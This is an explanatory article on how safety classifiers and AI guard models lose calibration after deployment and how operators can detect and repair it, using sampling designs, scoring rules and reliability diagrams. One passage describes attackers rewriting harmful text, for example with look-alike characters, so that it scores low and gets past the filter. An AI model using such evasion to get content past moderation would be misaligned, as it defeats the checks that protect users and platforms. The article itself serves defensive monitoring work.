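# How safety classifiers lose calibration after deployment, and how to track and restore it

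## What a harm score claims and how the claim can become false

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text, sometimes with an image, and returns a harm score between 0 and 1 for how likely the content is to be harmful. Websites run these classifiers on readers' comments, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and on the chatbots' replies. The score can be read as a probability, in which case about 70% of all messages with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be harmful. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of harm in this way. A classifier that is calibrated at launch may not be a year later, because people's language, the mix of users, attackers' tricks or the classifier itself has changed. This loss of calibration is called calibration decay, and it matters to anyone who sets a cutoff, staffs a review team or reports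 how much harmful material a system lets through.

### Where the classifiers sit and what uses their scores

The best-known classifier for comments is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered for free since 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day and served the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). Publishers can use its scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments or let readers filter what they see (Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). The service closes on December 31, 2026 (Jigsaw, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

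In AI systems, guard models do the same job. They are usually language models fine-tuned to sort text into safe and unsafe. Prompt screening checks the user's message before the AI system answers it, and response screening checks the answer. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, Meta's first public guard model, treated these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly supply them. They used one model for both, with a differently worded instruction for each. Response screening can also run before the answer is complete. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a guard that rescores the answer after each sentence and stops it once the score reaches a set level.

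That set level is called a threshold, and applying one is the simplest way to use a score. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for a comment system, by default rejects any comment whose Perspective score exceeds 0.8. Scores can also help select content for review. In its developer guide, OpenAI suggests using them for routing, audit trails and human review, and advises against treating them as automatic blocking decisions. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy in which the guard decides alone when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the example to a human or a stronger model. A version with calibration training handled about three-quarters of the test examples itself, close to the planned share. Without that training, the guard handled only about two-fifths, which would have left three-fifths for review instead of a quarter.

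Researchers use scores to estimate prevalence, the share of a body of text that is harmful. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 50 used it to measure online discourse, 29 to filter the training data of language models, and 61 to evaluate language models, for instance by labelling their outputs as toxic or not. Published claims about how risky an AI model is can therefore also depend on a harm score that the people making the claims did not check themselves.

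### How a classifier arrives at a score

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a typical toxicity classifier. A neural network turns the comment into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer combines these into a single number z, which can take any value. The sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

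A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives about 0.88 and a z of −2 gives about 0.12. During training, the developers minimise a penalty (cross-entropy) whose average is lowest when the output equals the true proportion of toxic labels. So there is reason to expect the model's output to be roughly a probability, at least on text like its training data.

A guard model gets its harm score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Llama Guard's developers trained it to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so the score is available before the model has written anything. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method, which takes the model's raw values (logits) for the two label tokens, ignores all other tokens, and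 rescales them into two probabilities that add up to 1.

s = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(z_unsafe) turns this into σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), the same sigmoid as before, applied to the gap between two logits. The rescaling discards how much probability the model assigned to all other words. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06, "safe" 0.02 and everything else 0.92, the score is 0.75.

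Developers compute harm scores in different ways, and the method affects the score. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of different spellings of "Yes" and "No" among the likeliest tokens before comparing them. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's guard, uses a formula with two adjustable settings, a temperature and a smoothing term. With no smoothing, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75 without changing how messages rank. *FlexGuard* (2026) has the guard write out a risk score as text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" each account for the text, which yields a log-likelihood ratio. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and converting it to a probability requires the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

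Many services return a score for each category, such as hate or violence, and these scores are often combined into one before they reach the user. Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the overall score when they compared such services. This is reasonable for ranking messages, but it tends to underestimate the probability that a message breaks any rule. If a message has a 0.4 chance of being hateful and a 0.4 chance of being violent, and messages like it are never both, the chance that it breaks some rule is 0.8, while the highest score is only 0.4.

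### Calibration and discrimination

Write Y = 1 for a harmful item, Y = 0 for a harmless one, and S for the score. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that it produces,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

The condition applies to groups of items with the same score, because a single message is either harmful or not. It also depends on who decides what Y is. Perspective's documentation, as restated in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), defines a score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. In OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), scores are the probability that content violates the relevant policies. A poll of ordinary readers could test Perspective's claim but would be a poor test of OpenAI's.

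Research on guard models often uses a related definition of calibration. Liu and colleagues compare a guard's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts are right, so a harm score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Any classifier that meets the condition on harm scores also meets this one, but a classifier can meet this one while its harm scores are wrong. If 100 messages score 0.9 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and none are harmful, the verdicts are right 180 times out of 200. That matches the guard's 90% confidence, but both harm scores are too high.

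Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items, whatever they mean as probabilities. Two toy classifiers show that a classifier can have either property without the other. Suppose ten messages arrive and two are harmful.

- Classifier A gives both harmful messages 0.6 and all eight harmless ones 0.4. Its ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. Its probabilities are badly wrong, since every message at 0.6 is harmful and no message at 0.4 is. Anyone who averaged the scores to estimate prevalence would get 44% instead of 20%.
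- Classifier B gives every message 0.2, the base rate. It is perfectly calibrated and the prevalence estimate is exact, but it is no help at all in choosing which message to block.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective scores with human ratings, counting a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The share of toxic comments rose with the score, so the scores helped rank comments by toxicity. But toxic comments never outnumbered benign ones in any score band, even from 0.9 to 1.0, where a calibrated score would imply that at least 90% were toxic. One compliment containing a swear word scored 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic.

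Vendors mostly publish evidence of discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate harmful content from harmless content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each of 13 harm categories, with values from 0.637 to 0.950. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave all 13 values unchanged but ruin any calibration the scores had. The document gives no calibration figure that a buyer could use to check OpenAI's statement that the scores are probabilities.

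Researchers have disagreed about whether Perspective's scores are probabilities. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of toxic output from language models, treated them as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated because, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the reference set was half toxic and half non-toxic. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a score can be a correct probability on an even split and wrong elsewhere. Where 1% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.9 that was calibrated on an even split corresponds to roughly one toxic comment in twelve. Scores are always calibrated on a particular stream of items, and that stream changes after launch.

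### How the claim becomes false after launch

The kinds of change are named according to which part of the relation between an item, x, and its correct label, y, has shifted.

Covariate shift is a change in which items arrive, P(x), while the chance that a given item counts as harmful, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose half the messages with a score of 0.3 come from a news site, where 10% of them are harmful, and half from a gaming forum, where 50% are. The score is right on average. If the forum's share grows to three-quarters of these messages, 40% of them are harmful and 0.3 is too low, even though the harm rate within each source hasn't changed. A classifier that output P(y | x) exactly would stay calibrated. Real classifiers are right only on average over the mix they were fitted to, and a response guard's mix changes whenever the AI system it checks starts to write differently.

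Label shift is a change in the base rate, P(y), while the distribution of content within the harmful and harmless classes, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a harassment campaign ends and the harmful share of traffic falls from 10% to 1%. If the score was calibrated before, messages that score 0.9 are now harmful only about 45% of the time.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself, which happens when the definition of harmful changes or the same words take on a new meaning. When an innocent emoji becomes a coded insult, for example, the classifier keeps giving it the old low score. A rewritten content policy changes P(y | x) overnight.

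When the classifier or its underlying model changes, the same text gets a different score, even if the traffic and the rules stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or change logs. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version in 2023, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its scores would be much more consistent across future models, but it still warns developers in its current guide that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on the scores as it upgrades the model.

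Some people deliberately evade classifiers by rewriting harmful text until it scores low. Lees and colleagues imitated a crude version of this by swapping letters for look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and every classifier they tested ranked comments less accurately as the share of swapped characters rose. Evasion is in one sense another change in which items arrive, but because attackers keep the versions that get through, harmful items collect among the low scores, where a threshold lets them pass.

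### Why nothing signals the failure

Unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, the operator of a safety classifier often never learns whether a given message was harmful, because a person has to read it to find out. The system records the message, the score and the action that followed, but not the label y. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive, and that periodic offline checks may find it only after days or weeks.

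Ordinary service statistics are ambiguous. If the classifier blocks fewer messages this month, users may be behaving better, or they may have learned what gets past it. The available labels are a biased sample of the traffic, since moderators read what the classifier flags and users appeal what it blocks. A harmful message with a score of 0.05 goes through, and the error goes unrecorded unless somebody complains, so errors among low scores can last the longest. In pure concept shift, the same messages arrive and get the same scores, and only the right answer changes, so no statistic computed from messages and scores alone can reveal it.

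Software can also record a score when the model returned none. Some operators use reasoning models as monitors, and these models work through hidden intermediate steps before they answer. With replies capped at 16 tokens, Leong got no valid score in 100 attempts from any of three such models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). The hidden steps used up the tokens, so the replies were empty. A program that converts empty replies into a default score then logs what look like ordinary scores.

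## Choose and sample the labels that scores are checked against

To check harm scores, an operator has to get people or models to label some of the traffic. The operator first decides what counts as "harmful" and which messages to label. Either decision can change the calibration curve, which gives the share of harmful messages at each score, even if the classifier and the traffic stay the same.

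### What the label means

A label can record whether one randomly chosen person objects to a message, whether most members of a panel object, or whether the message breaks a written policy. The first two give different calibration curves, even though they sound alike. Suppose a score exactly equals the share of readers who would object, and five randomly chosen readers label each message.

| Score | One given reader objects | At least three of five object | At least one of five objects |
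|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 100% |

These scores are perfectly calibrated to a single reader's opinion. As predictions of the majority vote, scores below 0.5 are too high and scores above 0.5 are too low. All of them are far too low as predictions of whether anyone will object. The size of these errors depends on the number of readers. At a score of 0.3, the chance that at least one reader objects is 66% with three readers and 97% with ten.

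Researchers use all of these rules. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) counted a tweet as toxic if any annotator objected, on the grounds that a post that makes anyone uncomfortable deserves a flag. In a toxicity dataset that *Venire* (2024) used to test a panel review system for online communities, 29% of individual ratings were "toxic", but the majority vote was "toxic" for only 21% of comments. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) compares Perspective's scores with majority votes, which is reasonable for choosing a threshold but would be the wrong test of Perspective's claim about individual readers.

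Annotators need detailed guidelines to apply a policy consistently. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Agreement was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal opinion on whether a post was hateful and 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech, which did not improve agreement (0.15).

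Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave Perspective's published one-sentence definition of toxicity to five annotators with weeks of training and asked them to label 1,000 tweets addressed to British election candidates. One annotator labeled 12 tweets toxic and another labeled 103, and inter-annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.37. The researchers had drawn the tweets evenly from across the range of Perspective scores, so calibrated scores would have implied about 500 toxic tweets. Every annotator's calibration curve lay well below the scores, so the scores were too high by any annotator's labels. The size of the error, however, depends heavily on whose labels are used.

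The question annotators are asked also affects their labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) collected 20 labels for each of 2,000 online comments under two conditions. One group said which of three features a comment had, without seeing the rule that prohibited them, and the researchers then applied the rule. The other group saw the rule and said whether the comment broke it. The second group found fewer violations, by less than 8 percentage points on average for comments and by 15 to 20 points in similar tests with photos of meals and dogs. Labels from a checklist of features can therefore make scores look too low. If the score is supposed to predict a breach of policy, annotators should see the policy and judge whether the content breaks it.

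### The argument over majority votes

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that calibration should not be measured against a majority label where people genuinely disagree. The paper imagines a classifier that predicts exactly how annotators would split on every item. If the split is 60 to 40, it gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6. Its most probable answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower. Expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, counts that difference as miscalibration.

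They tested this on pairs of sentences with 100 annotations each, which earlier researchers had selected because annotators disagreed about them. The all-knowing classifier had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a single fitted number, cut the ordinary model's ECE to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the annotators' split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues recommend measuring that distance for each item. For a harm score, it is the gap between the score and the share of annotators who object.

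A correction fitted to majority labels can even increase this distance. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with one cluster of items on which annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label is always the same in the ambiguous cluster, so fitting to it pushes confidence towards 100%, although only 70% of annotators chose that label.

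*Express Your Doubts* (2025) replies that Baan and colleagues confuse the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. If 10% of people believe the Earth is flat, a well-informed model shouldn't give that claim a probability of 10%. Likewise, if three annotators in ten misread a clause in a content policy, that doesn't give the message a 30% chance of breaking it. The same four researchers (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) had already moved some way towards this view in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, which treats human disagreement and model error as separate kinds of uncertainty and argues that one set of probabilities cannot express both.

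The operator can settle most of this dispute by stating what the score is meant to predict. The all-knowing classifier's 0.6 correctly forecasts what one annotator will say, but not the majority verdict, which is certain. A majority label makes sense when a majority makes the actual decision, as on a review panel. Checking Perspective's claim about readers requires individual labels from a random sample of the relevant readers. Checking OpenAI's claim about policy violations requires trained annotators who have the full policy, with a senior reviewer to settle disagreements.

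One label per message is enough to check a claim about individual readers. Tao and colleagues found that, on all their benchmarks, fitting to one randomly drawn annotation per item worked as well as fitting to the full distribution of annotations. An operator with a budget of 1,000 labels can therefore label 1,000 messages once instead of 200 messages five times, provided the annotator for each message is chosen at random.

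### Language models as labellers

Language models label text far more cheaply than people do. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants cost 8.3 cents per label with people and about a tenth of a cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Models can agree well with people on benchmarks. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used the small model GPT-5-Nano to label pairs of prompts and responses under a written policy. It agreed with the human labels on 91.9% of 16,422 pairs in one dataset and 93.0% of 11,708 pairs in another. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.838 and 0.766. Kappa is lower for the second dataset, despite its higher raw agreement, because chance alone would produce about 70% agreement there, against 50% in the first.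 Raw agreement is even less informative in live traffic, where nearly everything is harmless and chance agreement is therefore higher still.

A labeller that does well on a benchmark can still badly overcount a rare harm. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human labels on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, people agreed with 87% of GPT-5.6's "unsafe" verdicts. On randomly drawn posts they agreed with only 31%, and the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached 55%. Harmless posts are so common in a random sample that false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false alarm rate is low. People judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, but GPT-5.6's labels would have put the figure at about 5%. A perfectly calibrated classifier checked against those labels would have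 seemed to score posts much too low. The error is too large to ignore, although these percentages are rough because the random sample contained only 27 unsafe posts.

People should therefore check a random sample of the model's labels, including some of the messages it labeled harmless. Asking several models can't replace this check, because models can share the same mistakes. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did on harmful election posts. The paper also found that annotators' demographics affected their labels, so a new group of human annotators can also move the curve.

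### When the labeller changes

Hakimi and colleagues used four model configurations to label the same 25,974 comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of them hostile when prompted with two short questions about each comment, and 30.2% when prompted with a single general one. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 labelled 30.6% hostile with its reasoning mode on and 32.0% with it off.

Suppose an operator labels January's traffic with the first version and February's with the second. The measured rate of harm rises by nearly two-fifths, and the classifier's scores look too low, although neither the comments nor the classifier has changed. The operator can't tell this from real calibration decay using the monthly figures alone. Sandoval and Topcu, who needed stable labels for a drift monitor, used a dated version of GPT-5-Nano, stored every label and reused the stored labels when they reran their experiments.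 Storing labels this way makes an experiment repeatable, but new traffic still needs new labels.

The best protection is to have annotators relabel a fixed set of messages at regular intervals. A few hundred messages from across the score range, including borderline cases, would be a sensible start. The operator labels them carefully once, keeps them private, and then mixes them into each new batch so that annotators can't tell which ones they are.

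If the labels on the fixed set change while the policy stays the same, the labeller has probably changed, and a new curve from that batch isn't comparable with the old one. If the labels hold steady but the curve for new traffic moves, the cause is more likely to be the traffic or the classifier. Running the current classifier on the fixed set helps to tell which, because a changed score on an unchanged message means the classifier has changed.

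Human annotators may start objecting to an old message because a word in it has become an insult, which is concept shift rather than labelling error. A senior reviewer should therefore read the messages whose labels changed before anyone blames the labeller. When an operator replaces a labeller on purpose, the old and new ones should both label the same messages for a while. The operator should also add new messages to the set regularly, because old ones contain no new slang, but should keep the original messages so that comparisons can go back to launch.

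### Why flagged and reported messages are not enough

The easiest labels to get are those moderators already produce when they review flagged and reported messages. Such a sample can be misleading, as Majumdar and colleagues' results for Bluesky show. People judged 83.7% of the flagged posts unsafe, and 34.6% of the unflagged posts that most resembled them. In a random sample, every post that Bluesky had flagged was unsafe, but Bluesky had flagged only 12% of the unsafe posts. A team that reviewed only flagged posts would have found the flags fairly accurate but would not have seen the unsafe posts that Bluesky missed.

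If moderators review a random sample of the messages above a score threshold, their labels give a correct calibration curve above the threshold but can't show calibration below it. Labels from user reports are worse because they distort the curve itself, since users are more likely to report a harmful message than a harmless one with the same score. Suppose 1,000 messages score 0.05 and 50 of them are harmful, and users report 20 of the harmful messages and 19 of the harmless ones. Just over half of the reported messages are harmful, so a correct score of 0.05 looks about ten times too low.

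Choosing messages by score doesn't cause this problem, as long as the choice among messages with the same score is random. Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that such a sample preserves the calibration curve even when it contains far more high-scoring messages than the traffic does. Sampling by score does distort the base rate, so the operator has to correct for it afterwards.

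### Sampling across score bands

A purely random sample measures the calibration curve for a rare harm poorly, because it contains hardly any high scores. The simplest alternative is to divide the score range into bands and label the same number of messages in each. Vidgen and colleagues took 50 tweets from each of 20 bands.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, instead divides a fixed number of labels so as to estimate the base rate as precisely as possible. If band h contains N_h messages and a share p_h of them is harmful, its number of labels n_h should be proportional to

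N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

A score band gets more labels if it is large or if it contains a mix of harmful and harmless messages. The operator doesn't know each band's harm rate in advance, so they have to estimate it from a pilot or an earlier round of labeling. Wu and Resnick used a loose version of this method to choose about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

Suppose a service handles a million messages a month, and the operator labels 200 messages from each of three bands.

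| Score band | Messages in traffic | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful messages in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 950,000 | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 4,750 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 40,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 4,000 |
| Above 0.7 | 10,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 6,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 600 | 141 (23.5%) | 14,750 |

The naive base rate is 141 harmful messages out of 600, or 23.5%. To correct it, the operator weights each label by the number of messages it represents, which is 4,750 in the lowest band, 200 in the middle and 50 in the highest. This gives 14,750 harmful messages in a million, a base rate of about 1.5%, so the naive figure is about 16 times too high. If the operator had reviewed only the top band, 60% of the sample would have been harmful, and the review would have missed nearly three-fifths of all harmful messages.

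Almost a third of the estimated harm comes from one message labelled harmful in the lowest band. The estimated base rate would have been 1.0% if the sample had contained no such message, and about 2% if it had contained two. Neyman allocation would move most of the labels to that band. The next table compares three ways to allocate the 600 labels, assuming that the harm rates above are correct. The standard error is the typical size of the error from random sampling.

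| Design | Labels in low, middle and high bands | Standard error of base rate | Standard error of harm rate in high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | about 570, 24, 6 | 0.49 points | about 20 points |
| Equal | 200, 200, 200 | 0.48 points | 3.5 points |
| Neyman | 479, 86, 35 | 0.34 points | 8.3 points |

Sampling equally from each score band estimates the base rate only slightly better than random sampling does, but it measures the high scores that lead to blocking far better. Neyman allocation is better for reporting how much harm there is. An operator who needs both can start with equal numbers from each band and add labels in the lowest one.

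Any overall measure of calibration error should use the same weights, since otherwise the rare high scores count for far too much. Operators should therefore store each label with its band and the chance that a message in that band had of being selected. They can recount the messages in each band every month without labelling any more of them, because the classifier already scores all the traffic.

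## Measure calibration with scoring rules and reliability diagrams

Once operators have labels, they can compare the classifier's scores with those labels. A scoring rule gives the average penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A reliability diagram shows which scores are too high or too low. Operators need both because the average penalty can also rise for reasons unrelated to calibration.

### The Brier score and log loss

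Each labelled message has a score s and a label y, which is 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if not. The Brier score is (s − y)². The log loss is −ln(s) for a harmful message and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one. The operator averages either penalty over the labelled messages, weighting each message by the number of messages in the traffic that it represents, and a lower average is better.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the true probability has the lowest expected penalty. For the Brier score, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a message has a chance p of being harmful and the classifier gives it a score of s. The expected penalty is

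p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p − 2ps + s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on s, and (s − p)² is zero only when s = p, so any other score has a higher expected penalty.

Some natural-looking penalties fail this test, such as the absolute difference between s and y. If a message has a 10% chance of being harmful, the correct score of 0.1 has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while a score of 0 has only 0.10. Tuning a classifier to minimise absolute error would therefore push every score below 0.5 down to 0.

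The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they treat confident mistakes.

| Score given to a harmful message | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

A single harmful message with a score of exactly 0 makes the average log loss infinite, however good the other scores are. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from solar flare forecasting, where the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log loss. The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that log loss treats it as "an unforgivable sin" to call a very unlikely event impossible.

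Rounding alone can make a safety classifier's log loss infinite. A system that stores three decimal places records a score of 0.0003 as 0, and the log loss is infinite if that message is harmful. The usual remedy is to set a minimum score, but the choice of minimum affects the result. A harmful message recorded as 0 adds 6.9 to the total log loss if the minimum is 0.001, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. The operator should store unrounded scores and keep the same minimum from month to month.

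For rare harms, however, the sensitivity of log loss is useful. Suppose 1% of a large group of messages are harmful and the classifier gives them all a score of 0.001, which is ten times too low. The Brier score is less than 1% higher than it would be if every message got the correct score of 0.01 (0.00998 instead of 0.00990), while the log loss is 25% higher (0.070 instead of 0.056).

Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses from acting at each possible threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, a missed harmful message counts nine times as much as a false alarm. The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight. Log loss gives a threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5.

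An operator who only blocks messages scored above 0.8 can therefore rely on the Brier score, while one who sends every message scored above 0.01 to review should also track log loss. If nobody has chosen a threshold yet, a Murphy curve shows the average loss at every threshold. In the solar flare example, Dublin's forecasts were better at thresholds up to about 0.3, and the Korean forecasts were better above 0.5.

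### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate calibration from the other things that affect a Brier score. Group together all messages with the same score. Group k makes up a share w_k of the traffic, has a score of s_k, and contains a share h_k of harmful messages. The base rate is h. Then

Brier score = Σ w_k(s_k − h_k)² − Σ w_k(h_k − h)² + h(1 − h).

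- **Reliability** is the first term, the average squared gap between the scores and the actual harm rates. Despite its name, a high value is bad, and a calibrated classifier has a reliability of 0.
- **Resolution** is the second term. It measures how far the groups' harm rates lie from the base rate, so it is high when the scores separate harmful from harmless messages well.
- **Uncertainty** is the third term and depends only on the base rate. It equals the Brier score of a classifier that gives every message the base rate.

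The formula follows from the proof above. The average penalty within group k is (s_k − h_k)² + h_k(1 − h_k). The first term, averaged over all groups, is reliability. The second term is the variance of the labels within the group. Its average over all groups is the total variance, h(1 − h), minus resolution, the variance between groups.

Brier scores are hard to compare between streams with different base rates because the uncertainty term, h(1 − h), depends on the base rate h. A classifier that predicts the base rate for every message has a Brier score of 0.17 where 22% of messages are harmful, and 0.0099 where 1% are. A low Brier score for a rare harm may therefore mean very little until the operator compares it with h(1 − h).

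### The same classifier at launch and later

Suppose an operator labels 1,000 messages at launch and another 1,000 some months later. The classifier gives only three scores, and it gives each one as often in the second sample as in the first.

| Score | Messages | Harmful at launch | Harmful later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 35 (35%) |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 65 (65%) |
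| All | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 220 (22%) |

At launch the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Later, its low scores are too low and its other scores are too high. An operator who watched only the distribution of scores would see no change. Comparing the mean score with the base rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both equal 0.22 at launch and later. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call such a match "global balance" and warn that it is strictly weaker than calibration. A simple correction to all the scores can produce global balance while individual scores remain wrong.

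The Brier score does reflect the change, rising from 0.106 per message at launch to 0.158 later. At launch, the 800 messages with a score of 0.1 contribute 80 × 0.81 + 720 × 0.01 = 72, those at 0.5 contribute 25, and those at 0.9 contribute 9, for a total of 106 over 1,000 messages. The later contributions are 104, 25 and 29, for a total of 158. The middle group contributes 25 both times, although its harm rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, because a score of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the label.

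Murphy's formula divides the increase as follows.

| | Launch | Later | Effect on Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0105 | +0.0105 |
| Resolution | 0.0656 | 0.0241 | +0.0415 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1716 | 0.1716 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1060 | 0.1580 | +0.0520 |

The later reliability, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.0105. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, so it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.08.

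Lost calibration accounts for only about a fifth of the increase in the Brier score. The operator can repair that part by recalibrating. Replacing the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65 lowers the Brier score to 0.1475. No other replacement can lower it further, because messages with the same old score always receive the same new one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that this limit applies to every proper scoring rule. Log loss rises from 0.362 to 0.505, and lost calibration accounts for about a quarter of that increase.

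Suppose the operator blocks a message only if it is at least 90% likely to be harmful. At launch, this rule blocked 100 messages. After recalibration it blocks none, because the classifier has lost resolution and can no longer identify any group of messages in which more than 65% are harmful.

Resolution can fall because the classifier misses information in the text, such as a new slang term, in which case retraining may help. It can also fall because the messages have become more ambiguous, in which case the classifier needs more context, such as the preceding conversation. The Brier score can't distinguish these causes, so a sensible first step is to read some of the misjudged messages.

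The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also detects lost resolution. It is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. In the example it falls from 0.79 to 0.67. Recalibration leaves it at 0.67, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, the operator sorts the labelled messages into bins by score. For each bin, they plot the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful messages on the vertical axis. If messages within a bin had different chances of being selected, the operator uses the sampling weights to calculate both figures. A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration.

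Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the bin's mean score rather than its centre. This makes a large difference for safety classifiers. If most scores between 0 and 0.1 are close to 0.005, placing the point at the bin's centre, 0.05, would make a calibrated classifier appear to give scores ten times too high.

Scores are too high where the curve is below the diagonal and too low where it is above. A curve entirely below the diagonal is typical of a fall in the base rate. In the worked example, the later curve starts above the diagonal at (0.1, 0.15) and crosses it to reach (0.5, 0.35) and (0.9, 0.65), so the scores have become too extreme at both ends. A flat curve would mean that the scores no longer carried information about harm.

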